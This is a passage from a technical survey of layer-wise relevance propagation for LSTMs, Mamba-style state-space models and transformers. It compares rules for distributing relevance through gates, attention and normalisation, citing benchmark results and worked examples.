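| Proportional | $\frac{z_g}{z_g + z_s} R_p$ | $\frac{z_s}{z_g + z_s} R_p$ | 2.25, −1.25 |
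| Absolute values | $\frac{\lvert z_g \rvert}{\lvert z_g \rvert + \lvert z_s \rvert} R_p$ | $\frac{\lvert z_s \rvert}{\lvert z_g \rvert + \lvert z_s \rvert} R_p$ | 0.64, 0.36 |
| Half | $\frac{1}{2} R_p$ | $\frac{1}{2} R_p$ | 0.5, 0.5 |

All four rules conserve relevance. The proportional rule applies the formula for sums to a product, which makes little sense. Doubling the signal and halving the gate would leave the product unchanged but change the shares, and the shares become huge when the two factors add up to nearly zero. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, had to add a stabiliser of 0.2 to the denominator for this rule, where 0.001 was enough for the others.

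Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) proposed signal-take-all in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*. This rule assigns all the relevance of a gate-signal product to the signal and none to the gate. They reasoned that the gate has already had its effect in the forward pass. A nearly closed gate makes the product small, so the product gets little relevance from the sum above it. The gate's value therefore affects how much relevance the signal receives.

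*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* adds a derivation from deep Taylor decomposition, which needs a reference point where the product of gate and signal is zero. The sigmoid gate never reaches zero, so the signal must be zero at that point. The product's slope with respect to the gate is then also zero, so all the relevance goes to the signal. The result is exact if the signal passes through a ReLU or no activation function. It is approximate with tanh, since for an input of 2 the linear term is 2 while tanh gives 0.96. Relevance derived this way measures what the signal adds compared with no signal, with the gate left unchanged.

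### From one time step to the next

With signal-take-all, the rest of the backward pass needs only the basic rule. The following steps are those in Hao (2020), in *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*. At the last token, the relevance of the hidden state $h_t$ passes unchanged to the cell $c_t$, because the output gate takes nothing and tanh is an ordinary activation function. The cell is a sum of old and new content, so its relevance divides in proportion:

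$$R(g_t) = R(c_t) \odot \frac{i_t \odot g_t}{c_t}, \qquad R(c_{t-1}) = R(c_t) \odot \frac{f_t \odot c_{t-1}}{c_t} + R(h_{t-1})$$

The candidate $g_t$ is in turn a function of a sum, with contributions from the token, the previous hidden state and a bias. Adding up over the candidate's entries $k$, the token receives

$$R(x_t) = \sum_k R(g_{t,k})\, \frac{(W_g x_t)_k}{(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g)_k}$$

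and $h_{t-1}$ receives the corresponding share with $U_g h_{t-1}$ in the numerator. That share is the term $R(h_{t-1})$ above, so the previous cell collects relevance by two routes, directly from the next cell and through its own hidden state. The same steps then repeat until the first token.

If we ignore the route through the hidden state, the relevance of what the network wrote at step $s$ has a simple form:

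$$R(g_s) = \frac{R(c_t)}{c_t} \odot \Big(\prod_{r=s+1}^{t} f_r\Big) \odot i_s \odot g_s$$

The product of forget gates shrinks exponentially unless the gates stay close to 1. When it shrinks, early tokens correctly get little relevance, because the cell retains little of their information.

A made-up example with a single cell shows how the map treats the gates' own influence. "Keys" adds 0.8 to the cell, "cabinet" subtracts 0.2, the other words add nothing, and the forget gate is 0.9 at each of the three tokens after "keys". The cell ends at $0.8 \cdot 0.9^3 - 0.2 \approx 0.383$. If the preference for "are" is five times the cell value, it is 1.92, of which "keys" gets 2.92 and "cabinet" −1.00. If "cabinet" also lowers the forget gate to 0.5 at its own token, the preference falls to 0.62, with 1.62 for "keys" and still −1.00 for "cabinet". "Cabinet" has reduced the preference by another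 1.3 by erasing part of the cell, but the map shows this as a lower score for "keys".

### Sentiment and arithmetic

The first trials of signal-take-all were on film reviews. Arras and colleagues compared LRP with squared gradients as ways to explain an LSTM that sorts sentences into five classes, from very negative to very positive. For the class "very negative", the gradient gave high scores to both negative and positive words, including "thrilling", while LRP marked "horrible" and "disaster" as evidence for the class and "funny" as evidence against it. Across the test set, the words with the highest gradient scores for "very positive" included "broken-down" and "mournfully", while LRP's top ten included "funnier" and "charm", but also "wall". LRP's maps are more plausible, but the network chose the right class for only 46.3% of sentences, so a map that matches a reader's sense of the words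 is weak evidence about how the network chose.

Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, therefore built a task with a known answer. The network reads a sequence of numbers and has to add two of them, or subtract the second from the first. Each step has two input slots. The two numbers to be added or subtracted appear in one slot, at random positions, and distractors fill the other slot at all remaining steps. The team trained 50 LSTMs with one memory cell for each operation, using sequences of 4 to 10 steps. On 2,500 test sequences of 13 or 14 steps, the mean squared error stayed below 0.0001. Since the target is a sum or difference, the relevance of each number should increase in proportion to its value, or decrease in proportion if the network subtracts it. All other steps should receive zero relevance.

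They tested the four LRP variants, gradient×input, leave-one-out (with the input set to zero) and contextual decomposition, which Murdoch, Liu and Yu had introduced for LSTMs in 2018. During the forward pass, contextual decomposition splits every hidden state into a part $\beta$ that stems from a chosen word or phrase and a part $\gamma$ that stems from the rest of the sentence. Activation functions would mix the two, so the method replaces them with linear approximations that keep the parts separate. The phrase's score is the dot product of the final $\beta$ with the output weights. The method can score whole phrases, but it needs a separate forward pass for each one.

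The table gives the average correlation of relevance with the first and second number, and the share of all relevance, ignoring signs, that fell on those two numbers in the subtraction task.

| Method | Addition | Subtraction | Share on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1, 1 | 1, −1 | 100% |
| LRP, signal-take-all | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.99, −0.99 | 99% |
| Gradient×input | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.98, −0.99 | 98% |
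| Leave-one-out | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.99, −0.69 | 25% |
| Contextual decomposition | 1.00, 1.00 | −0.26, −0.50 | 49% |
| LRP, half | 0.29, 0.51 | 0.08, −0.29 | 42% |
| LRP, absolute values | 0.07, 0.12 | 0.01, −0.23 | 15% |
| LRP, proportional | 0.01, 0.10 | 0.03, −0.08 | 15% |

Unlike addition, subtraction depends on the order of the numbers, so the network needs its gates to track which came first. Arras and colleagues suspect that leave-one-out fails because the networks were trained only on sequences with exactly two numbers to combine, and don't process a sequence reliably when one is missing. They say contextual decomposition fails because its linear approximations are poor when the gates are saturated.

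They call the test necessary but not sufficient, and it also seems to favour signal-take-all. With one cell and these ranges of numbers, the numbers have to pass through the candidate, which is the path signal-take-all follows. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* reports that the rule's results get worse when the network has more memory cells, which suggests that the gates then carry some of the numbers too. So the rule passes the test when the gates only control the flow of information, but in a trained network they may also carry information themselves.

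Arras and colleagues also tested the methods on real sentences by removing up to three words from film reviews of at least ten words, starting with the most relevant, and recording how far accuracy fell. On a scale where random removal scores 0 and leave-one-out on the class probability scores 100, signal-take-all scored 97, contextual decomposition 92, gradient×input 66 and the proportional rule 15. The other two LRP variants did no better than chance. When the researchers instead removed the least relevant words from misclassified sentences, which should help the network, signal-take-all scored 49, contextual decomposition 36 and gradient×input 31. Gradient×input had done about as well as signal-take-all in arithmetic, so the difference between them did not appear in the one-cell networks. Leave-one-out had failed at subtraction but did well here, where the test itself consists of removing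 words.

### An event that only opens a gate

*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* gives the opposite case, using a simple game. A player moves left or right along a line that has coins and a moneybag on it. Coins count only if the player already has the moneybag, and the player gets the whole reward at the end. An LSTM learned to predict this reward from the record of a game. Its cells had no forget or output gates, and its input gates received only the outputs of other cells, so an event in the game could affect a gate only by first changing a cell.

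Signal-take-all assigned relevance to the coins but none to the moneybag. The proportional and half rules assigned relevance to the moneybag and to the moves that led to it. One part of the network had learned to store the fact that the player had the moneybag, and this opened the input gate of another part that counted coins. The moneybag contributed only through that gate, and signal-take-all never passes relevance to gates. When the other rules did so, a little of the relevance stayed in the cells and never reached an input. The published comparison shows individual games instead of error rates, but signal-take-all's failure to credit the moneybag follows directly from how the rule is defined.

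Here a reader who took the signal-take-all map as a list of what mattered would miss the one event without which the reward would be zero. But the rule does sometimes assign relevance to words that act on other words. For the sentiment network, Arras and colleagues averaged relevance over 213 two-word phrases in which a negation like "not" turned a positive word negative. Towards the class "negative", the negation had an average relevance of 2.5 and the positive word −1.4, so at least part of the negation's effect must have travelled through the signals. Whether a word's influence appears in the map depends on how the network implements it, which the map alone does not show.

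### Subject and verb in an LSTM

Hao used signal-take-all to test whether an LSTM language model identifies the subject of a sentence or relies on accidental regularities. Gulordava and colleagues had trained the model, which has two layers of 650 units, on English Wikipedia. Using sentences from ten grammatical templates, Hao attributed the difference between the logits of the singular and plural verb forms to the input words, and counted how often the subject noun had the largest absolute relevance.

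| Example | Correct verb | Subject has top score |
|---|---|---|
| The senators laugh | 100% | 65% |
| The customer that hates the dancer laughs | 87% | 46% |
| The surgeon in front of the ministers laughs | 84% | 32% |
| The farmers smile and swim | 99% | 25% |
| The officers that the parents hate laugh | 69% | 16% |

The two percentages have a correlation of 0.65 across the ten templates, from which Hao concludes that the model does match verbs with their subjects. The maps also showed exceptions. In "The farmers smile and swim", the first verb and "and" scored highly, so the model may simply copy the number of the first verb. In sentences like the last one, the second noun and its verb outscored the subject even when the model was right, and Hao attributes the model's slight advantage over guessing there to luck with surface cues. The word "like" also had high relevance, which led Hao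 to find that the model prefers "like" to "likes" because "like" is also a preposition. Leaving out sentences with either form raised accuracy on one template from 81% to 95%.

Hao claims more than these results show in describing attribution as a way to determine directly the reasoning behind a model's decision. In sentences such as "The surgeon in front of the ministers laughs", the model was right far more often than the subject had the highest score, and ten templates are a small sample for a correlation. "The" often scored as highly as the noun after it, although it has the same form before singular and plural nouns. Hao suggests that "the" scales the noun's contribution, since the two scores tend to have opposite signs, but the basic rule alone could produce this pattern. When the noun's embedding and the previous hidden state push the candidate in opposite directions and nearly cancel,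 their shares become large with opposite signs, and the hidden state's share flows back to "the". The finding about "like" has stronger support because Hao checked it by changing the test sentences.

### Moving rewards back to their causes

The moneybag game belongs to research on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Learning is slow when the reward comes long after the actions that earned it. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) trains an LSTM to predict the total reward from the full sequence of states and actions, divides the prediction among the steps, and gives each step its share as an immediate reward. In the video game *Bowling*, for instance, this moves the points given at the end back to the moments when the player steers the ball.

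Arjona-Medina and colleagues considered three ways for RUDDER to divide the prediction among steps: LRP, integrated gradients, and the change in the LSTM's prediction from one step to the next. They chose the last because LRP and integrated gradients use information from later in the sequence to score a step, so the same action in the same situation can receive different rewards, which makes learning noisy. Across 52 Atari games, RUDDER learned faster than the method it was built on in 32 and slower in 20, with the clearest gains where rewards came late. The experiments did not use LRP, so these results are not evidence about it. Such experiments would also be a lenient test of any attribution method. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that redistributing the reward leaves the best strategy unchanged, so wrong scores can slow the learner down without changing what it should learn.

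If the last state of a game displays the score so far, the LSTM can read the reward off that state and ignore everything before it. An attribution faithful to the LSTM would then credit the final state and not the move that earned the points, and better propagation rules could not solve this. RUDDER avoids the problem by feeding the LSTM the differences between successive states. Faithful scores reflect what the model used, which may not be what caused the outcome.

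### Selective state-space models

State-space models also read a sequence in order and carry a state along, but they update it with a linear formula. In Mamba, the best-known recent type, the coefficients of this formula depend on the input:

$$h_t = \bar{A}_t h_{t-1} + \bar{B}_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

$\bar{A}_t$ acts as a forget gate and $\bar{B}_t$ as an input gate. Because the model recomputes them for each token, it can keep some tokens and drop others, which is why researchers call such models selective.

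Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, started from gradient×input and looked for the places where it fails to conserve relevance. They found three, and repaired each by treating some quantity as a constant in the backward pass:

| Operation | Why the total changes | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| SiLU activation, $x \cdot \sigma(x)$ | The slope counts the effect of $x$ on $\sigma(x)$ as well | Hold $\sigma(x)$ constant |
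| State update | The coefficients also depend on the input | Hold $\bar{A}_t$, $\bar{B}_t$ and $C_t$ constant |
| Output gate, $z_A \cdot z_B$ | Both factors depend on the input, so the total doubles | Hold half of the product constant |

At $x = 2$, for example, SiLU outputs 1.76, but gradient×input gives 2.18. Holding $\sigma(2) = 0.88$ constant turns the function into multiplication by 0.88, so gradient×input also gives 1.76. Once the coefficients of the state update are constant, relevance divides between $\bar{A}_t h_{t-1}$ and $\bar{B}_t x_t$ as it does between old and new content in an LSTM cell. In practice, one marks these quantities as constants in the code and computes ordinary gradient×input, which takes one forward and one backward pass. Some relevance is still lost to biases.

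In terms of the LSTM rules, MambaLRP applies signal-take-all to the state update and the half rule to the output gate. The half rule is a surprising choice, given how badly it did on LSTMs. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both rules for the output gate with a deletion test. They removed tokens in order from most to least relevant, then separately in the reverse order, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's logit. A higher score is better, and a random order scores about zero. The half rule scored higher than signal-take-all on both film reviews (1.98 against 1.58) and images (4.72 against 3.59).

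The proposed explanation for the half rule's advantage is that it stays closer to the direction of the gradient. The kind of gate probably matters too. An LSTM gate is a sigmoid, for which LRP gives erratic scores when the input is close to zero. Mamba's output gate is a SiLU, which is zero when its input is zero and grows without limit for large positive inputs, so it can carry information as well as control how much passes through.

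Repairing the state update matters most. Without that repair, the scores fell to 0.58 on film reviews and 0.14 on images, while leaving out the SiLU repair made little difference. Plain gradient×input scored 0.08 and −0.02, and integrated gradients scored 0.86 and 1.22. Noise may account for part of the gap, but restoring conservation clearly came with much better rankings.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues then used the method to study Mamba's use of long-range context. They had a model with 130 million parameters continue 127 long texts of up to 8,192 tokens, and located the ten most relevant earlier tokens for each generated token. Most were among the last few tokens, but some came from all over the text. When the model completed the date of an album with "1972", for example, earlier dates were relevant. This is consistent with the model being able to retrieve distant information. However,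 the method holds $\bar{A}_t$ constant, so the analysis leaves out the tokens that made retrieval possible by keeping that coefficient high along the way.

### Giving the gates a share

Two methods from late 2026 do send credit to the gates. Both explain the difference between the model's output on the real input and its output on a reference input, and both split products by the same rule. If a gate changes from $a^0$ to $a$ and a signal from $b^0$ to $b$, the change in their product divides into

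$$R_{\text{gate}} = b^0 \Delta a + \tfrac{1}{2} \Delta a \Delta b, \qquad R_{\text{signal}} = a^0 \Delta b + \tfrac{1}{2} \Delta a \Delta b$$

where $\Delta a = a - a^0$ and $\Delta b = b - b^0$. Each factor gets the effect of its own change and half of the joint effect. With a gate that goes from 0.5 to 0.9 and a signal that goes from 0 to 2, the product rises by 1.8, of which the gate gets 0.4 and the signal 1.4.

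The older rules are special cases. If both factors are zero in the reference, each gets half the credit. If the signal is zero in the reference and the gate is the same as in the real input, the signal gets all the credit. The dispute over product rules is therefore largely about what to compare the input with, as it was for the rules that divide sums. In the moneybag game, if the reference were a game without the moneybag, the gate would have a different value there and would get credit.

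*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to language models, including Qwen3.5-9B. This model combines attention with Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer in which one gate sets how much of the memory to retain and another sets how strongly to correct it. The reference is the same prompt with the tokens under study replaced by an end-of-text marker. In one example, a passage names both the playwright William Shakespeare and the composer William Walton, and the words "the author of the play" determine which name is relevant to the answer. These words play the same role for the names as the moneybag did for the coins. On Qwen3.5-9B, the method did better than FlashTrace, an earlier method for long responses, on 9 of 13 tasks by one deletion measure and on 12 by another.

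*MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) does the same for VMamba, a state-space model for images, and extends the rule to products of three factors. Kakati and Puhan compared their method with MambaLRP by covering image regions in order of relevance. MambaLIFT ranked the regions better when they were filled with the mean colour, but the two methods did about equally well when the regions were blurred. Crediting the selection coefficients therefore brought no clear advantage on the blurring test.

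MambaLIFT also computes separate totals for selection, memory and the model's other mechanisms, and these add up almost exactly to the difference in the output. When Kakati and Puhan intervened on the mechanisms, the effects did not add up in the same way, so a mechanism's share of the relevance was not an estimate of how much the output would change without it.

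## Transformers with the attention weights held fixed

In every attention head of a transformer, a weight multiplies a value and both depend on the same input, much as in the gated products of an LSTM. Transformers also have normalisation layers, which divide a vector by a measure of its own size. The basic LRP rule was made for weighted sums and covers neither operation. Gradient×input can be applied to both, but its scores may then add up to much more or much less than the output, or to almost nothing. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) derived the error in each case and proposed a fix that takes a few lines of code.

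### How the total goes wrong

The sum of gradient×input over a set of inputs has a simple meaning. It is the rate at which the output grows when we scale up all those inputs together:

$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \frac{d}{ds} f(s x)\Big|_{s=1}$$

For a linear function without a bias, this rate equals the output, so the scores sum to the output. For attention and normalisation, we can find the sum by working out how the output changes when we scale the input.

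Write $m_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h}$ for the match between the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$, and $y_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$ for what the head collects at position $i$. Scaling up the values makes $y_i$ grow at the rate $y_i$, as it should. Scaling up the keys makes each match $m_{ij}$ grow at the rate $m_{ij}$, which sharpens the softmax. Each weight then changes at the rate $a_{ij}(m_{ij} - \bar m_i)$, where $\bar m_i$ is the average match under the current weights. The head's output therefore changes at the rate

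$$\sum_j a_{ij}\,(m_{ij} - \bar m_i)\, v_j = \operatorname{Cov}_i(m, v)$$

This is the covariance between matches and values, with each position counted according to its attention weight. Scaling up the queries has the same effect again. If $R$ stands for gradient×input, the total is

$$\sum R(\text{values, keys, queries}) = \sum_i R(y_i) + 2 \sum_i \operatorname{Cov}_i(m, v) \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_i}$$

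The last term would be zero if matches and values were unrelated, but Ali and colleagues expect some covariance because both come from the same hidden states. A head increases the total if it attends most strongly to the positions with the largest values, and reduces it if it attends to the smaller values.

Normalisation causes a more severe error. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, with a small constant $\varepsilon$ to prevent division by zero:

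$$y = \frac{x - \bar x}{\sqrt{\varepsilon + \operatorname{Var}[x]}}$$

Doubling $x$ doubles the numerator and very nearly doubles the denominator, so the output hardly changes. The rate of growth is close to zero, and so is the sum of the scores:

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}[x]}{\varepsilon + \operatorname{Var}[x]}\right) \sum_i R(y_i)$$

With a variance of 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.00001$, about one part in 100,000 of the relevance remains.

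Individual scores can still be large, because positive and negative scores can cancel. RMSNorm, a simpler variant used in the Llama models, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. For the vector (1, 7), the root mean square is 5, so the result is (0.2, 1.4). If the output is the sum of these two numbers, 1.6, the natural shares are 0.2 and 1.4, but gradient×input gives 0.17 and −0.17. The second entry contributes more but gets a negative score, because raising it also raises the denominator, which shrinks the first normalized entry.

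The position of the normalisation layers determines how much of the relevance they affect. In BERT, an older model that processes a whole sentence at once, they come after each addition to the residual stream, so all relevance has to pass through them. In GPT-2 and Llama, they come before attention and before the MLP, so relevance can bypass them through the residual stream. Only the final normalisation, directly before the logits, has no bypass, so the gradient×input scores of the hidden state entering it add up to almost zero, whatever the logit is.

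### The repair

Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights and the denominator of the normalisation as constants while they compute the explanation. The values the model computes remain the same. Both operations become linear, so the basic rule applies to them. For attention it gives, entry by entry,

$$R(v_j) = \sum_i \frac{a_{ij} v_j}{\sum_k a_{ik} v_k}\, R(y_i), \qquad R(q_i) = R(k_j) = 0$$

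In normalisation, the constant denominator cancels, so each entry receives relevance in proportion to its contribution to the numerator. For the vector (1, 7), the shares are 0.2 and 1.4.

Later papers call this method CP-LRP. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) defines it as treating the attention output as linear in the values and giving zero relevance to the attention weights, queries and keys. This is the signal-take-all rule for LSTM gates, with the attention weight as the gate and the value as the signal. The argument from deep Taylor decomposition also applies, because a softmax weight, like a sigmoid gate, is never exactly zero.

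Two made-up heads show what the rule measures. Each attends to "keys" and "cabinet", and each value is a single number, which supports "are" if positive. Both heads output 1.25. For leave-one-out, we delete one token, and the softmax then gives all the attention to the other. Each pair of numbers gives "keys" first and "cabinet" second.

| | First head | Second head |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 2, −1 | 2, 1 |
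| Attention weights | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.75 |
| Output | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Gradient×input, total | 2.49 | 0.84 |
| CP-LRP | 1.5, −0.25 | 0.5, 0.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 2.25, −0.75 | 0.25, −0.75 |

CP-LRP's scores sum to the output in both heads, while gradient×input's sum to twice the output in the first head and two-thirds of it in the second. But in the second head CP-LRP gives "cabinet" the highest score, even though deleting "cabinet" would raise the output from 1.25 to 2. CP-LRP counts the positive value that "cabinet" adds to the sum, but not the attention it draws away from "keys", which has a larger value.

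CP-LRP thus measures what each position contributed, given where the head attended. It cannot explain why the head attended there, which is often the more interesting part of the computation. In the passage about William Shakespeare and William Walton, for example, the phrase "the author of the play" may affect the output through a query that matches one name better than the other. The map would then assign relevance to the name, but none to the phrase for its effect on the query. The phrase could still get relevance if another head had copied some of its content into the residual stream. As with the moneybag that opened a gate, a word with little relevance in the map may have had little effect on the output, or it may have changed where the model attended.

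The same limitation applies to normalisation, although it probably matters less. An entry that makes the whole vector larger reduces the influence of all the others, and CP-LRP leaves out this effect.

### Which repair matters more

To test conservation, Ali and colleagues plotted the output of two trained transformers against the sum of the input scores, with one point per example. With both repairs, the points lay close to the diagonal, and Ali and colleagues attributed the remaining deviations to biases. For gradient×input on a digit classifier, the sum was almost anticorrelated with the output, so the scores can't have been shares of the output.

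They also tested the rankings by replacing every token in a sentence with a marker for unknown words, then recording the probability of the correct class as they restored the real tokens from most to least relevant. The area under this probability curve is larger if the first few tokens are enough for the prediction. They did this for seven text datasets and used a similar test on graphs of molecules and digits.

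| Method | IMDB film reviews | SST-2 film reviews | Emotions in tweets | Mean of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.673 | 0.664 | 0.516 | 0.535 |
| Gradient×input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.652 | 0.728 |
| Attention weights constant | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.675 | 0.737 |
| Normalisation constant | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.777 |
| Both constant | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.750 | 0.783 |

Using both repairs gave the best result on all nine datasets, but nearly all of the gain came from the normalisation repair. Holding only the attention weights constant helped little on average and slightly hurt on IMDB. These results strongly support CP-LRP's treatment of normalisation but provide little evidence on whether to exclude queries and keys. They are also consistent with AttnLRP, which repairs the normalisation in the same way but propagates relevance through the attention weights.

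Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) found in *HiLRP* that holding the attention weights constant conserved relevance better in transformers that classify images. CP-LRP, which does this, retained 0.82 of the relevance, against 0.29 with AttnLRP's rule for the softmax. On a standard vision transformer, however, the softmax rule was better at placing relevance on the object. The researchers kept CP-LRP as their default because they wanted scores that decompose the logit, and accepted the poorer localisation. Anyone who mainly wants to find the object could reasonably choose the softmax rule.

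Neither repair handles positional encoding, the part of the model that represents word order. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) points out that LRP methods for transformers have ignored it, and that this also violates conservation.

Ali and colleagues also used CP-LRP to look for gender bias in DistilBERT, a small transformer trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They attributed the difference between the positive and negative outputs to the input words, then collected the relevance of every name in the dataset. Relevance was distributed similarly for male and female names, but "lee", "barry" and "coen" contributed most to a positive classification, and "saddam", "hussein" and "castro" were among the names that contributed most to a negative one. They argue that this method is less prone to confounding than correlating names with predictions, because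 it separates a name's contribution from that of the other words.

That separation is only partial, because the other words help set the attention weights that CP-LRP holds constant. The scores also don't show why a word has the effect it does. In film reviews, "coen" most likely refers to the directors, and a model could have learned that critics like their films without learning anything about male names in general.

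### Earlier attempts

Researchers had already applied LRP to transformers, including to find out which attention heads mattered most. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, used it to measure how much a translation model relies on the source sentence, and how much on the words it has already produced, when it chooses each new word. This measurement requires relevance to be conserved, so that the two shares add up to 1.

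Voita and colleagues gave an English-to-French model the beginning of an unrelated French sentence as if the model had written it. The source sentence's share of the relevance dropped at every later position, even when the false beginning was a single token. This is consistent with hallucination, a known failure in which a model produces fluent text that has little to do with the source.

The direction of this result is more trustworthy than the exact shares. For the softmax and normalisation, Voita and colleagues used a Taylor expansion around zero and spread its constant term equally over the inputs. They also counted only positive contributions, because the heatmaps that included negative ones did not show "reasonable contribution patterns". Choosing a rule this way favours results that look plausible, and another rule could have divided the total differently between source and target.

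In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) propagated relevance through both factors of each matrix product. They proved that this does not always conserve total relevance, so they rescaled the two factors' relevance to restore the total. The rescaling also prevented the two branches of a residual connection from getting huge relevances of opposite sign when they nearly cancel.

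These relevances are only an intermediate step. For each block $b$ of the transformer, Chefer and colleagues multiply the relevance $R^{(b)}$ of the attention matrix by its gradient, entry by entry. They set negative results to zero, average over heads, and add the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection. Then they multiply the matrices of all blocks:

$$\bar A^{(b)} = I + \operatorname{mean}_{\text{heads}}\big(\nabla A^{(b)} \odot R^{(b)}\big)^+, \qquad C = \bar A^{(1)} \bar A^{(2)} \cdots \bar A^{(B)}$$

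The map is the row of $C$ for the special token that the model uses to predict the class. After these steps, its entries no longer add up to the logit, even though the original relevances were conserved. Discarding negative values removes evidence against the class, and adding the identity matrix introduces amounts unrelated to the output. Achtibat and colleagues note that the result approximates a mean squared relevance. Relevance is already roughly an attention weight times its gradient, so multiplying by the gradient again brings it closer to a square, which loses the sign of the relevance.

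The maps did well on the tests Chefer and colleagues chose. When used to outline objects in photographs, they classified 79.7% of pixels correctly, compared with 73.5% for rollout, a method that multiplies attention matrices across layers, and 51.1% for an LRP rule that counts only positive contributions. Masking the pixels they ranked highest also reduced the classifier's accuracy fastest. Chefer and colleagues say they aimed for good benchmark results, and the maps may well be useful for finding objects. But an entry twice as large as another does not represent twice the contribution to the logit. LRP also may not be the main reason the maps did well. According to Achtibat and colleagues, Chefer's group later dropped the relevances, kept the attention weights and their gradients, and found the maps more faithful for one type of attention layer.

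### LRP by freezing

Software for LRP used to replace the backward pass of every layer with a hand-written rule. CP-LRP and MambaLRP need much less custom code. PyTorch's `detach()` function leaves a value unchanged in the forward pass but makes backpropagation treat it as a constant. To compute CP-LRP, one detaches the attention weights and the denominators in layer normalization, runs ordinary backpropagation, and multiplies each activation by its gradient.

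The proof for attention takes two steps. With the weights frozen, the gradient reaches a value vector only through the weighted sum, so $\partial f / \partial v_j = \sum_i a_{ij}\, \partial f / \partial y_i$. Multiplying by $v_j$, entry by entry, and writing $R(y_i) = y_i\, \partial f / \partial y_i$ gives

$$v_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial v_j} = \sum_i a_{ij} v_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_i} = \sum_i \frac{a_{ij} v_j}{y_i}\, R(y_i)$$

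which is the CP-LRP rule. Arras and colleagues prove the same for each kind of layer in a transformer. Linear layers need no change, because gradient×input already gives the basic rule there. Multiplying activations by gradients also involves no division, so it needs no stabilising $\varepsilon$.

Activation functions need the same fix as SiLU in Mamba. GELU, common in language models, multiplies its input by $\Phi(x)$, the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. At $x = -1$ its output is −0.16, but its slope is negative, so gradient×input gives +0.08, which has the wrong sign. Freezing $\Phi(x)$ gives a score of −0.16. A gated MLP, which many recent models use, multiplies two transformed copies of the same vector. Freezing half of the product applies the half rule, as at Mamba's output gate. The choice of which parts to freeze below follows *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle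 and colleagues, 2025).

| Operation | Formula | Frozen part | Error without freezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | $(x - \bar x) / \sqrt{\varepsilon + \operatorname{Var}[x]}$ | The denominator | Total falls almost to zero |
| GELU, SiLU | $x\,\Phi(x)$, $x\,\sigma(x)$ | $\Phi(x)$, $\sigma(x)$ | Total changes and can switch sign |
| Attention | $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$ | The weights $a_{ij}$ | Total changes by twice the covariance |
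| Gated MLP | $g(x) \odot u(x)$ | Half of the product | Total doubles |

Attention and gated MLPs contain similar products, but the table gives them different rules. In attention, all the relevance goes to the value, while in a gated MLP it is split equally between the two factors. Either rule would conserve relevance in either place, so the difference needs another justification, such as how well the resulting scores predict the effect of an intervention.

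Arras and colleagues report that freezing was incomplete in the first implementations, including that of Ali and colleagues. These used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and used the ordinary gradient for the activation functions of the MLPs. Arras and colleagues credit Eberle and colleagues with the first version that covered a whole transformer, in 2023. Results published under the name LRP can therefore come from different rules.

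Freezing also saves time. Ali and colleagues measured 0.012 seconds per explanation with both repairs and 0.017 seconds for plain gradient×input, because backpropagation can skip the frozen branches. Arras and colleagues compared freezing with an implementation in the LXT toolbox that computes relevance explicitly in every layer, which LXT's developers now label the "slow version". The comparison used AttnLRP, which freezes less than CP-LRP, and covered 1,000 sentences and two types of graphics processor. Freezing was 1.83 to 1.98 times as fast on BERT and 1.54 to 1.61 times as fast on a Llama model with a billion parameters.

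The drawback is that mistakes are easy to miss. If one normalisation layer remains unfrozen, the code still runs and produces a map. Nishankar and colleagues found that this can happen by accident, because a widely used library of image models contains variants of the normalisation layer that bypass a general patch. The relevance of each token then added up to exactly zero in the deeper layers, but the maps could still place their highest score on the object and so pass the usual localisation test. Their program now stops if any normalisation layer runs unfrozen. The zero-bias check that Arras and colleagues suggest would also catch the error.

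## Transformers with relevance passed through the attention weights

When the attention weights are held fixed, relevance can be assigned to the name "William Shakespeare" but not to the words "the author of the play" for making a head attend to that name. Achtibat and colleagues designed AttnLRP to account for both. It passes relevance from a head's output to both the values and the attention weights, and from the weights to the queries and keys. It leaves the forward pass unchanged and still needs only one backward pass.

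### From a head's output to its queries and keys

A head's output at position $i$ is the sum $y_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$. AttnLRP divides the relevance of each entry $p$ of $y_i$ among the terms of this sum with the basic rule, and then splits each term's relevance equally between the weight and the value:

$$R(v_{jp}) = \sum_i \frac{a_{ij} v_{jp}}{2\,y_{ip}}\, R(y_{ip}), \qquad R(a_{ij}) = \sum_p \frac{a_{ij} v_{jp}}{2\,y_{ip}}\, R(y_{ip})$$

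Each value receives relevance from every position that attends to it, and each attention weight receives relevance from every entry of the value vector it multiplies. The factor of 2 in the denominators keeps the total relevance from doubling. In practice, the denominators also contain a small $\varepsilon$.

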